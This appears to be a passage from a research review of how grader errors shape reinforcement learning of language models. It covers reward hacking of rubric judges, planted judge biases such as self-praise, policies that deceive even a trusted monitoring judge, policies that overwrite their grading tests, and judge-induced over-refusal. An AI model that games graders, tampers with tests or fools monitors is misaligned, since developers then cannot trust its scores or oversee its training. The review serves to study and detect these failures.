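A rubric contains many criteria, so a lenient judge has many chances to give credit wrongly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies, not used in training, regraded the answers. On the untrained model's answers, 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts in medicine and 19.8% in science wrongly gave credit, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% of the strong judge's.

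Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had credited since the previous check. They measured the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

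The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so false credit was accumulating. A rising share alone would not show this, because once a policy runs out of real improvements, mistakes make up more of its new credit even if the judge makes no more of them. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each setting had a single training run, although 14B and 32B policies showed the same growth under the weak judge in medicine.

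The policy seemed to exploit the judges' general leniency rather than a single trigger. In a sample of more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria, 36% required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer did not state, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a loosely related point. These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for both judges, though the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes. So a policy can exploit such leniency by writing more text that almost meets the criteria.

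A more accurate judge cannot fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it graded without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to checking facts or avoiding faults. Many of these grades were false positives relative to the intended reward, even though the judge had applied the rubric correctly.

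### Biases planted in a rubric judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to see how long a policy takes to exploit them. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a 27B judge's score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a particular layout, self-praise, and phrases of blessing. They tested each on medical questions and on instruction following.

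The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. Wang and colleagues compared the starting point with how closely the feature was tied to success in the first 60 steps. They measured this association with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | step 68 |
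| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

Within each task, features more closely tied to success spread earlier. This pattern comes from only six runs, and how common a feature was at the start may also affect when it spreads. Wang and colleagues suggest that the other two biases were not exploited because their features were rare.

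The biases that took longest to spread did the most damage. Self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score to 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training. The two biases that spread early left it at 43.2 and 44.4. Self-praise also gave the lowest score on the instruction-following test. This fits the arithmetic results, in which the triggers that went with bad answers caused the collapses.

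After exploitation began, the features spread quickly, except for the layout. It took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The layout was also the hardest feature for the untrained model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the other three features in at least 95%.

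### When the second grader is fooled too

These studies detected exploitation by comparing the training grader's scores with those of a more trusted grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why the trend in the gap between them matters more than its size. A training grader that is too lenient by a constant amount produces a constant gap. If the gap widens during training, the policy is producing more of whatever the training grader overrates.

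The comparison fails if the policy learns to fool both graders. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the trusted judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, some with written reasoning and some without, and then trained policies with these smaller judges. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed only slightly on a fixed set of answers.

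In training with judges that did not reason, the training reward rose while the trusted judge's scores eventually fell. With judges that did reason, the trusted judge's scores also rose, but Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive the trusted judge too. One of these policies, an 8B Llama model, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

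A widening gap is therefore good evidence of exploitation, but a steady gap does not rule it out. The trusted judge in this experiment also supplied the training data for the smaller judges, so they probably shared some of its weaknesses. A panel of judges from several companies, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, should share fewer weaknesses with the training judge, though they acknowledge that it may still make the same mistakes.

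Developers can also look for signs of exploitation in the policy itself. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads only the prompts, answers and scores in a training log. It detected exploitation in all six runs and located the start of it to within 20 steps on average. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much less likely the policy was to write its rubric-guided answers when it could not see the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so it could indicate when to stop training. There are no reported results for either method on a policy that deceives strong judges, as Liu and colleagues' policy does.

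### Leaky tests that did little harm

Some false acceptances hardly affect what the policy learns, even when they occur every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an experiment on programming problems from MBPP, whose tests let some wrong programs through. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with either the original tests or a much larger set of extra tests, with five runs of 400 steps in each condition. The study fixed its main analysis in advance, including a rule that a difference of less than 1.5 points would count as no meaningful harm.

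The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But the models trained with the leaky tests finished only 0.20 points behind on held-out problems graded with the extra tests. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points, well within the margin. Gupta and Joshi also report that false acceptance did not grow over 800 steps.

One likely reason is that each problem's tests have different gaps. A wrong program that passes because one problem's tests don't include an empty list teaches the policy little about fooling the tests for another problem. Also, Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of the supposed false positives were really wrong on inspection, so the true error rate was lower than it looked.

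The result comes from a small model writing short programs, and a larger model might find weaknesses that this one did not. The upper limit also applies only to the average over all held-out problems. In an unplanned analysis, the models trained with leaky tests improved less on held-out problems whose own tests were leaky.

### What separates the cases

A policy can learn to fool a program as well as a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a program that graded logic puzzles asking for a general rule. It checked only whether the proposed rule gave the right labels for the examples, so a model could pass by listing the labels. That shortcut worked on every puzzle, and the true reward stopped improving after about 250 steps. The leaky programming tests were also deterministic, but their weaknesses did not carry over from one problem to the next.

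The policy also has to find the shared weakness. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, policies could overwrite the tests that graded them, and two of eight models learned to do so. The researchers also ran reinforcement learning on six models that had first been trained on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed. Chance also matters. In one experiment with a judge, ten runs differed only in their random seed, and five of them collapsed.

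Exploitation is also more likely when honest answers seldom earn a reward. The models in the arithmetic experiment ignored a trigger that earned a reward half the time, and they could learn to answer correctly far more often than that. On problems that a policy almost never solves, the same trigger would be the best source of reward. Gupta and Joshi likewise report that policies able to alter their grader returned to cheating most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

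Each of these experiments can only detect failures that appear before the run ends. Huang and colleagues' judge looked sound for about 450 steps, and self-praise took hold after 460 and 478 steps in Wang and colleagues' runs. All three graders would have looked safe if the runs had stopped at step 400.

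## Right answers that the grader rejects for a reason the model can learn

A policy can often escape a systematic false rejection by changing how it writes its answers. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that switched to Chinese because the checker in Egashira and colleagues' experiment rejected English, and others that learned to box the final answer because the checker looked for a box. Correct rollouts in the accepted form earn higher advantages than correct rollouts in the rejected form, so the false negative rate falls as the policy learns. Grader errors that the policy can exploit become more frequent instead.

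The policy can learn to avoid these rejections only if it sometimes writes an answer in a form that the grader accepts. Otherwise, it learns nothing from the problem. This may explain why false rejections across a whole domain led to a plateau in Egashira and colleagues' runs. The harm is greater if the policy can get a reward without answering, because rejecting right answers then makes declining relatively more rewarding, and the policy may learn to decline questions that it could have answered.

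### Format and notation in mathematics

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a widely used rule-based checker rejects right answers. The researchers had a 7B reasoning model answer each problem in the Big-Math collection four times, then gave the 226,000 answers that the checker rejected to two larger language models. Both models judged 87,000 of these answers, or 38.5%, to be right. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and agreed with the models on all but one.

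The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all responses as the paper's abstract says, so it is not the FNR. The collection has over 250,000 problems, which means about a million answers. If the checker could extract a final answer from nearly all of them, the FNR was roughly 10%. This fits the average of 7% to 14% that Gupta and Joshi report for rule-based checkers in mathematics.

The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, as when the key has "any odd number of participants" and the model answers "odd". Formatting and notation came next. A checker may not recognise, for example, that "k < −5" and the interval (−∞, −5) describe the same range. In some cases, whether the rejection is a mistake depends on what the reward is meant to accept. For example, the paper's categories also treat 85.71 as a right answer when the key has 600/7.

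Xu and colleagues then trained two Qwen models with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems and regraded the rollouts. The checker had wrongly rejected about 20% of them on average. The rate was probably this high partly because the researchers chose problems with low solve rates, and a problem looks hard if the checker rejects its right answers. Early in training, the checker marked all eight answers wrong on 50% of problems, but all eight were actually wrong on only 35%. On the other 15%, at least one answer was right, but the eight answers still added nothing to the update.

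They also give a proof that false rejections make each policy update smaller. The proof assumes that a training step doesn't change the gap in success rate between a policy trained with these errors and one trained without them. That cannot be true if one policy learns faster, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

The paper's remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5B-parameter model that reviews only the answers the checker rejects. It added about 6% to the training time. The table gives accuracy after training with the checker alone and with TinyV added.

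| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 → 68.7 | 62.7 → 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 → 73.4 | 79.8 → 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 → 43.4 | 48.2 → 53.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7 → 32.4 | 38.0 → 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 → 54.5 | 57.2 → 60.0 |

HardVerify-Math contains 250 problems on which the checker had rejected a right answer. It accounts for about 95% of the first model's average gain and more than half of the second's. The gains on the other tests are small or uneven, but they may be understated because Xu and colleagues graded those tests with the rule-based checker, which counted right answers in unusual forms as wrong.

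Avoiding problems that are hard to check did not help. Models trained on 5,000 easily checked problems from another collection scored 53.0 and 55.8 on HardVerify-Math, below the models trained on Big-Math with the faulty checker. The two collections may differ in other ways, but a developer who drops every problem that the checker handles badly could end up with a weaker model than one who tolerates the errors.

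TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it may reduce false negatives but add false positives. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. Like TinyV, the judge that Huang and colleagues' policy learned to exploit was a fine-tuned 1.5B model that reviewed a checker's rejections.

### When the policy can say "I don't know"

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied false rejections in a task where the policy could decline to answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on short factual questions, in 814 runs. Each run trained on 750 questions from one of three collections and tested the policy on about 750 others. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

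Suppose seven of eight rollouts give the right answer and one says "I don't know". With a perfect grader, the refusal gets an advantage of −2.65. If the grader instead rejects the right answer and accepts the refusal, the refusal gets +2.65 and the seven right answers get −0.38 each.

False rejections also change how sure the policy has to be before answering pays. An answer that is right with probability p earns FPR + J · p on average, while a refusal always earns 0.5. Answering is therefore better only if

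p > (0.5 − FPR) / J

With a perfect grader, the policy maximizes expected reward by answering when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. With an FNR of 38% and no false positives, that threshold rises to 81%. J is still 0.62, so right answers get more reward on average than wrong ones, but even a grader that is useful in this sense can train the policy to stop answering.

This happened with an ordinary answer key. On NQ-open, one of the collections, the key rejected 37% to 39% of the right answers, and these errors were spread over all kinds of questions. Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions, and in four of six Qwen runs the model ended up refusing every question.

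### Twelve answers about former capitals

Judges created a more selective problem. Yue and Vance used five judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, each of which estimated the probability that the policy's answer was right without seeing a reference answer. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

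On PopQA, another of the collections, 83% of the untrained Llama's answers were right, so any grader that accepts only 35% of all the answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones. The judge determines which right answers are rejected. At this acceptance rate, the Qwen judge's threshold for Llama's answers was about 0.98. The judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer.

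The training set had 17 questions about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then asked the trained policy for the capitals of other former states. It refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals that it had named correctly before training, including those of Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary, but only 1% of 65 present-day capitals.

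Strictness explains part of this loss. Llama policies trained with random rejections refused about as many questions overall and lost about half of the former capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, the researchers copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. The table gives the share of known former capitals that the trained policies refused on new questions. The first two columns of results use a copy of the Mistral judge that accepted 35% of answers. The last uses a copy of the Qwen judge that accepted as many answers as the answer key did.

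| Rejected, out of twelve | Llama, strict copy | Qwen, strict copy | Llama, lenient copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | not tested |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

Each figure averages only two or three runs, and the 31% comes from one run at 9% and another at 54%. But for both models, every run with all twelve answers rejected lost more of the category than any run with none rejected. The policies refused at most 6% of questions about present-day capitals in any of these settings.

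The trained policy can be more extreme than its judge. When Llama named a capital correctly, the strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of its answers for former states and 46% for present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. The reward may explain part of this. A policy that can recognise a kind of question but cannot predict the verdict on a particular answer does best to refuse every question of that kind if the judge accepts fewer than half of its answers, and to answer every one otherwise. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and Vance found that a rule based on expected reward did not account for the differences between judges.

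### Single answers and kinds of question

The trained policies mostly memorised the grader's verdicts on individual answers, without applying them to new questions. Yue and Vance tested this with a grader that used a hash, which turns text into an effectively random number, to choose about 35% of wrong answers to accept. On training questions, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers, because the policies had learned which ones earned a reward. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, as expected by chance.

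The next table compares errors by how much of their effect on training questions also appeared on new ones.

| Grading error | Effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers by hash | 1% |
| Rejecting right answers on a random half of each kind | 4% |
| Accepting the wrong answers that one judge favours | 9% |
| Rejecting right answers as a strict judge does | 17–27% |
| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
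| Rejecting right answers on eight recognisable kinds | 77–87% |

The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −20% to 35%, but overall, errors clearly carry over to new questions if they follow something the policy can recognise in the question or in its own answer. Whether the error is a false rejection or a false acceptance seems to matter less, and a direct test found no reliable difference in how much the two carry over.

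Policies also learned little from correct verdicts on single answers. Some were trained with the answer key, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, or a judge that saw the reference answer. These policies chose which questions to answer about as well as the untrained policy did when it sampled 32 answers and refused if they disagreed. They corrected about one more answer per hundred questions than policies whose grader knew no answers.

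### The policies still know the answers

To test whether the trained policies could still name the capitals, Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" and similar refusals while the policies wrote their answers. Llama policies trained with strict judges then gave the right capital for 95% of the former states they had refused to answer about, and Qwen policies did so for 90%. Most of these answers were the same as before training, so the policies had learned to refuse questions about former states even when they could answer them correctly.

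Refusing every question did more lasting damage. When forced to answer new questions, the four Qwen runs that refused everything on NQ-open got only 4% right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

Since a grader's knowledge of single answers carried over so little, Yue and Vance also tried a grader with no knowledge of the answers. They sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained policy and used the most common one as the key if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average, these policies scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the real answer key. They refused only 9% to 11% of the questions about former capitals that they could previously answer. The method worked less well where the policy was overconfident. On TriviaQA, the third collection, Qwen's consistent answers were often wrong, and it scored 3.4 points below the version trained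 with the real key.

### What the averages hide

A developer who monitored only accuracy and the refusal rate could easily miss the lost category. With the lenient copy, Llama refused 8% of the PopQA test questions when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 6% when it rejected them, even though it had lost most of the former capitals in the second case. Its average reward was also lower in that case, at 71.4 out of 100 compared with 74.1, but a developer couldn't tell from the average that the problem was with former states.

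The loss also occurred at thresholds that a developer might well choose. At thresholds where the real Qwen and Mistral judges accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored within about a point of its result at the usual threshold and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it refused 42% of the questions about former capitals with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge. The loss was 3% with the Gemma judge and 7% with the OLMo judge, and it varied widely between runs. A majority vote of five judges, set to be as strict as the 35% setting, did not prevent the loss.

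Error rates therefore need to be broken down by kind of question, as Gupta and Joshi also recommend. Yue and Vance suggest that before training, developers give the judge the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently and count the rejections for each kind of question. This check flagged questions of the form "In what country is X?". Llama policies trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of the new questions of this form that they had answered confidently and correctly before training. The figure was 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

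The check can miss a loss if the categories are too broad. Of the ten kinds of question counted for Llama, capitals had the lowest rejection rate, 18%, because most of the training questions were about familiar countries. But on new questions, many about former states or little-known places, training with the judges increased Llama's refusals more for capitals than for any other kind. The counts also did not predict which kinds Llama would refuse when the judges were as lenient as the answer key.

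The evidence comes from 7B and 8B models answering short factual questions from memory, with two to six runs in most settings. Three smaller models showed the same pattern more weakly. Yue and Vance used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and a KL penalty 200 times as strong as the one in the TinyV experiments. The policies changed 8% to 17% of their answers to new questions with the penalty and 22% to 94% without it. The finding that knowledge survives may therefore depend on this set-up. Yue and Vance also looked for the effect in open-ended requests that a model could refuse, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers did not concentrate in any category. That task could not test the effect, so they trained no model on it.

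## Why ranking answers correctly can matter more than judging each one correctly

In the experiments on factual questions, policies learned to refuse under strict judges because a refusal earned a fixed reward of 0.5. Without such a fixed alternative, GRPO compares a policy's answers only with one another. Taking two marks off every answer then has no effect on training, even if it makes the judge fail answers that deserve to pass. Training depends on whether the judge gives the better answers in a group higher scores.

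### Shifting and rescaling a group's rewards

Suppose a grader gives each answer a score of a·r + b instead of r, where a is positive. The group's average becomes aμ + b and its standard deviation becomes aσ, so the advantage is

(a·r + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (r − μ) / σ

Both constants cancel, and they can be different for every prompt. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so it cancels b but not a.

Other changes to the scores keep the order of the advantages but can change their signs. Suppose a grader scores two right answers 1.0 and 0.3 and six wrong answers 0.2 each. The grader has ranked every right answer above every wrong one, but the average is 0.31, so the second right answer gets an advantage of −0.05 and the update makes it slightly less likely.

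### Two opposite graders

For example, a policy might answer an easy prompt and a hard prompt eight times each, getting six answers right on the easy one and two on the hard one. Two graders each score all sixteen answers from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 5.

The harsh grader is especially strict on easy prompts. It scores right answers 2 and wrong answers 1 on the easy prompt, and right answers 4 and wrong answers 3 on the hard one.

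The averaging grader's scores reflect how hard a prompt is but don't distinguish between answers to the same prompt. It gives 7.5 to all eight answers to the easy prompt and 2.5 to all eight answers to the hard one. These scores match the policy's success rates, so the grader is right on average.

| | Harsh grader | Averaging grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pass or fail verdicts | 50% | 75% |
| Right answer scored above a wrong answer to the other prompt | 10% | 90% |
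| Right answer scored above a wrong answer to the same prompt | 100% | 0% (all ties) |
| Advantages under GRPO | same as a perfect grader's | all zero |

The harsh grader is worse by the first two measures, but training on its scores works as well as training on perfect grades. Training on the averaging grader's scores does nothing. However, the harsh grader is useful only if the developer uses its scores directly as rewards. If the developer converted them to pass or fail, every answer would get a 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

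### Ranking accuracy and Youden's index

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that the grader puts in the right order. If a tie counts as half right, the harsh grader has a ranking accuracy of 100% and the averaging grader has 50%, the same as guessing.

For a grader that only accepts or rejects, ranking accuracy depends only on J. Take one right and one wrong answer to the same prompt. The grader orders them correctly if it accepts only the right one and incorrectly if it accepts only the wrong one. Otherwise they tie. The probability of a correct order minus the probability of an incorrect one equals the probability of accepting the right answer minus that of accepting the wrong one, because the cases in which the grader accepts both cancel. That difference is J, so

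ranking accuracy = (1 + J) / 2

Raw accuracy equals this value only when the policy is right half the time or the FPR and FNR are equal. Ranking accuracy equals it at any success rate and with any mix of errors, so it isn't misleading on hard problems. The grader that rejects everything was 95% accurate when 5% of answers were right, but its ranking accuracy is 50%.

Papers differ in how they count ties when measuring ranking accuracy. If a grader's false positive and false negative rates are both 10% and its errors are independent, it ranks the right answer above the wrong one in 81% of right–wrong pairs, ties them in 18% and reverses them in 1%. Its ranking accuracy is 90% if ties count as half correct and 81% if they count as mistakes.

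Some of Rad and colleagues' programming runs come close to separating ranking accuracy from raw accuracy, though the researchers did not set out to do this. The raw accuracies below are calculated from the untrained model's success rate of 12.8%.

| FPR | FNR | Raw accuracy | Ranking accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 91% | 65% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 39% | 65% | +1.8 |
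| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | 41% | 45% | −12.6 |

The graders in the second and fourth rows both had raw accuracy near 40% throughout training, but one model improved and the other collapsed. The model also learned more with the grader in the second row than with the one in the third, even though the second-row grader was wrong more often. Rad and colleagues suggest that the limit on answer length may have caused part of the collapse.

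These runs used yes-or-no verdicts with random errors. The main studies of graded scores do not vary ranking accuracy while holding raw accuracy fixed, so for graded scores the claim that ranking can matter more rests on theory and indirect evidence.

### Why the distance between scores matters

Two graders can rank answers identically but differ in how far apart they score them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studies how this distance affects the speed of learning. The paper measures the distance by reward variance, the variance of rewards across the policy's answers to one prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two sampled answers, so it is low if the grader gives the policy's likely answers nearly the same score.

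Their main theorem sets a minimum training time. If V is the average reward variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise the intended reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

If V is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The formula does not include ranking accuracy, so the limit applies even to a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. The proof starts from an earlier result that low reward variance makes the gradient (the direction and size of the update) small. Razin and colleagues then show that the higher derivatives are small as well, so the gradient can't grow quickly enough to allow fast learning once training begins.

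A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. One ranks every pair correctly but gives all likely answers nearly the same score, so learning can take arbitrarily long. The other ranks almost every pair wrong but scores one very good answer far above the rest. The policy learns to give that answer, so the intended reward rises quickly. The proof assumes that each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter, so, unlike in a real language model, learning one answer does not help with similar ones.

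The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose one reward model gives a high score only to good answer A, and another only to good answer B. A policy that sometimes gives A but almost never B gets varied rewards from the first model and nearly constant rewards from the second, so it learns more from the first. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes gives B but almost never A.

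These theorems describe a simpler method than GRPO, which corrects part of the problem by dividing by σ, the standard deviation of a group's scores. If a reward model's scores for a group are all ten times closer together, this division restores the original advantages. Compression still does harm when something else, such as random variation in the grader's scores, doesn't shrink with it.

For example, suppose that half the answers in a large group are right, that right answers score 0.2 higher on average, and that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 1.41, compared with 2 without the random error. If right answers score only 0.02 higher and the random error stays the same, the gap falls to 0.20. Rounding has a similar effect because it can turn a small difference into a tie.

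### Training with accurate and inaccurate reward models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, to follow general instructions. They used the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for the intended reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training prompts came with the policy's own answers rather than answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also built a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, the sixth, and ArmoRM itself, all on the same scale.

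| Reward model | Reward variance | Ranking accuracy, policy's answers | Ranking accuracy, UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on 50% policy answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 0% policy answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, scores moved closer | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others but doesn't divide by σ. The intended reward rose more slowly with the compressed version of ArmoRM than with less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, the intended reward rose faster with one of the trained models than with ArmoRM itself. In longer runs, it levelled off sooner with the trained models and sometimes fell, because the policy began to exploit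 their errors.

After one pass, the increase in the intended reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with ranking accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of reward variance and overall ranking accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation comes largely from the compressed model. Among the five trained models, reward variance and ranking accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so it is impossible to tell from them which one mattered.

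The table also shows that benchmark results can be misleading. The reward model that did best on the UltraFeedback answers did worst on the policy's own answers, the only ones it grades during training. Razin and colleagues found that such models trained policies poorly and tended to encourage reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors.

Razin and colleagues then trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own reward the most, but the intended reward did not rise to match because RM-Gemma-2B ranked answers poorly. The most accurate reward model did not always produce the best policy either. They also trained with GRPO and report that the implications of their theory hold there too.

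Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported a similar puzzle, without a theory to explain it, in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained small T5 models to answer questions, using reward models stopped at different points in training. The best policies came from reward models of moderate raw accuracy. For relevance and completeness, these reward models also gave more varied rewards than the most accurate ones, as the later theory would suggest, but for factuality they gave less varied rewards. The evidence is weak because the reward models used to evaluate the policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models being tested.

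### True-or-false verdicts and ratings from 0 to 10

Reward resolution is how finely a grader separates the answers in a group, usually measured by how rarely they tie. A rubric judge that marks each criterion true or false produces many ties, because with five equally weighted criteria it can give only six different rewards. A judge that rates each of those criteria from 0 to 10 can give 51.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both the share of answer pairs within a group that have equal rewards and the share of groups in which every reward is equal. For example, a group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 has ties in 15 of its 28 pairs, or 54%, but its rewards are not all equal, so it still contributes to the update.

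They trained two small Qwen policies with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a 3B Qwen model or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B then scored each policy on two tests in its subject. Ratings produced fewer tied pairs in all eight training settings and fewer groups with identical rewards in seven. Policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge, but in only three of eight with the 3B judge.

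The overall result is weak evidence for ratings. If the two formats were equally good and the comparisons were independent, ratings would still win at least 10 of 16 about 23% of the time. The comparisons are not independent, since each trained policy contributes two of them. The result with the stronger judge is more convincing, although most of the gains are small. Seven comparisons showed gains of 0.005 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the eighth showed a drop of 0.002. In a smaller test with a 7B policy, ratings won three of four comparisons.

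Zhang and colleagues also checked the judges against three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, even though training on them mostly produced better policies. With the smaller judge, ratings were more accurate than verdicts in three of the four settings, but training on them didn't produce better policies overall.

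The study did not measure ranking accuracy, and its two accuracy figures measure different things, so this result does not directly support ranking over raw accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared each true-or-false verdict with a majority vote of the three models, and each rating with the models' average rating. A rating one point away from the average counts as 90% correct. A judge whose ratings are always two points below the average therefore counts as 80% accurate, even though it puts the answers in the same order.

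Another experiment in the same study shows that fewer ties do not always lead to a better policy. The true-or-false judges normally wrote an explanation before each verdict. When the smaller judge gave its verdict first, the share of tied pairs rose in all four settings, in one case from 26% to 34%, but the trained policies scored higher in all eight comparisons. The judge may have distinguished between the answers in the remaining pairs more reliably.

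When GPT-OSS-20B gave verdicts without explanation, tied pairs in one medical setting rose from 35% to 69%, and uniform groups from 6% to 39%. The trained policy's test scores were still 0.001 and 0.002 higher than before. The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run per setting, so they may not represent all of training.

### A judge that gives almost everything full marks

A judge that gives too many tied scores can contribute almost nothing. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to write plans that a second, fixed model turned into code. Half of the reward came from testing the code. The other half was a quality score for the plan, multiplied by how much the plan improved the second model's success rate.

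The quality score came either from a reward model trained to tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning about the same problem or from an untrained Qwen judge with the same rubric. The untrained judge gave full marks to 573 of 600 sampled plans. If such scores were independent, all eight plans would get full marks in about 69% of groups of eight.

| Reward | Average score on four coding tests |
|---|---|
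| No training | 50.5 |
| Code tests only | 52.3 |
| Code tests and untrained judge | 51.5 |
| Code tests and trained reward model | 54.9 |

Adding the untrained judge to code tests brought no gain over the tests alone, while adding the trained reward model raised the average by 2.6 points. Han and colleagues attribute the judge's result to its saturated scores, which left plans tied. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ties, because the trained model probably also ranked plans better when its scores differed.

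Ranking prepared examples well was not enough, either. The mathematics version of the trained reward model scored sound reasoning above flawed reasoning in 99% of held-out pairs. But when Han and colleagues used the coding version's score without multiplying it by the improvement in success rate, the average fell to 51.6. A well-reasoned plan can still fail to help the second model, so a grader that ranks plans by their reasoning may rank them poorly by the intended reward.

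### Checklists that rank worse on a benchmark but train better

A standard ranking benchmark can also rank graders in the wrong order. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scores answers against a list of yes-or-no requirements written for each instruction, using a 72B judge model and, where possible, a program. On RewardBench, which tests whether a grader prefers the better of two answers, checklist scores did worse than the reward model ArmoRM in three of four categories.

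| Category | ArmoRM | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Difficult chat | 76.8% | 80.7% |
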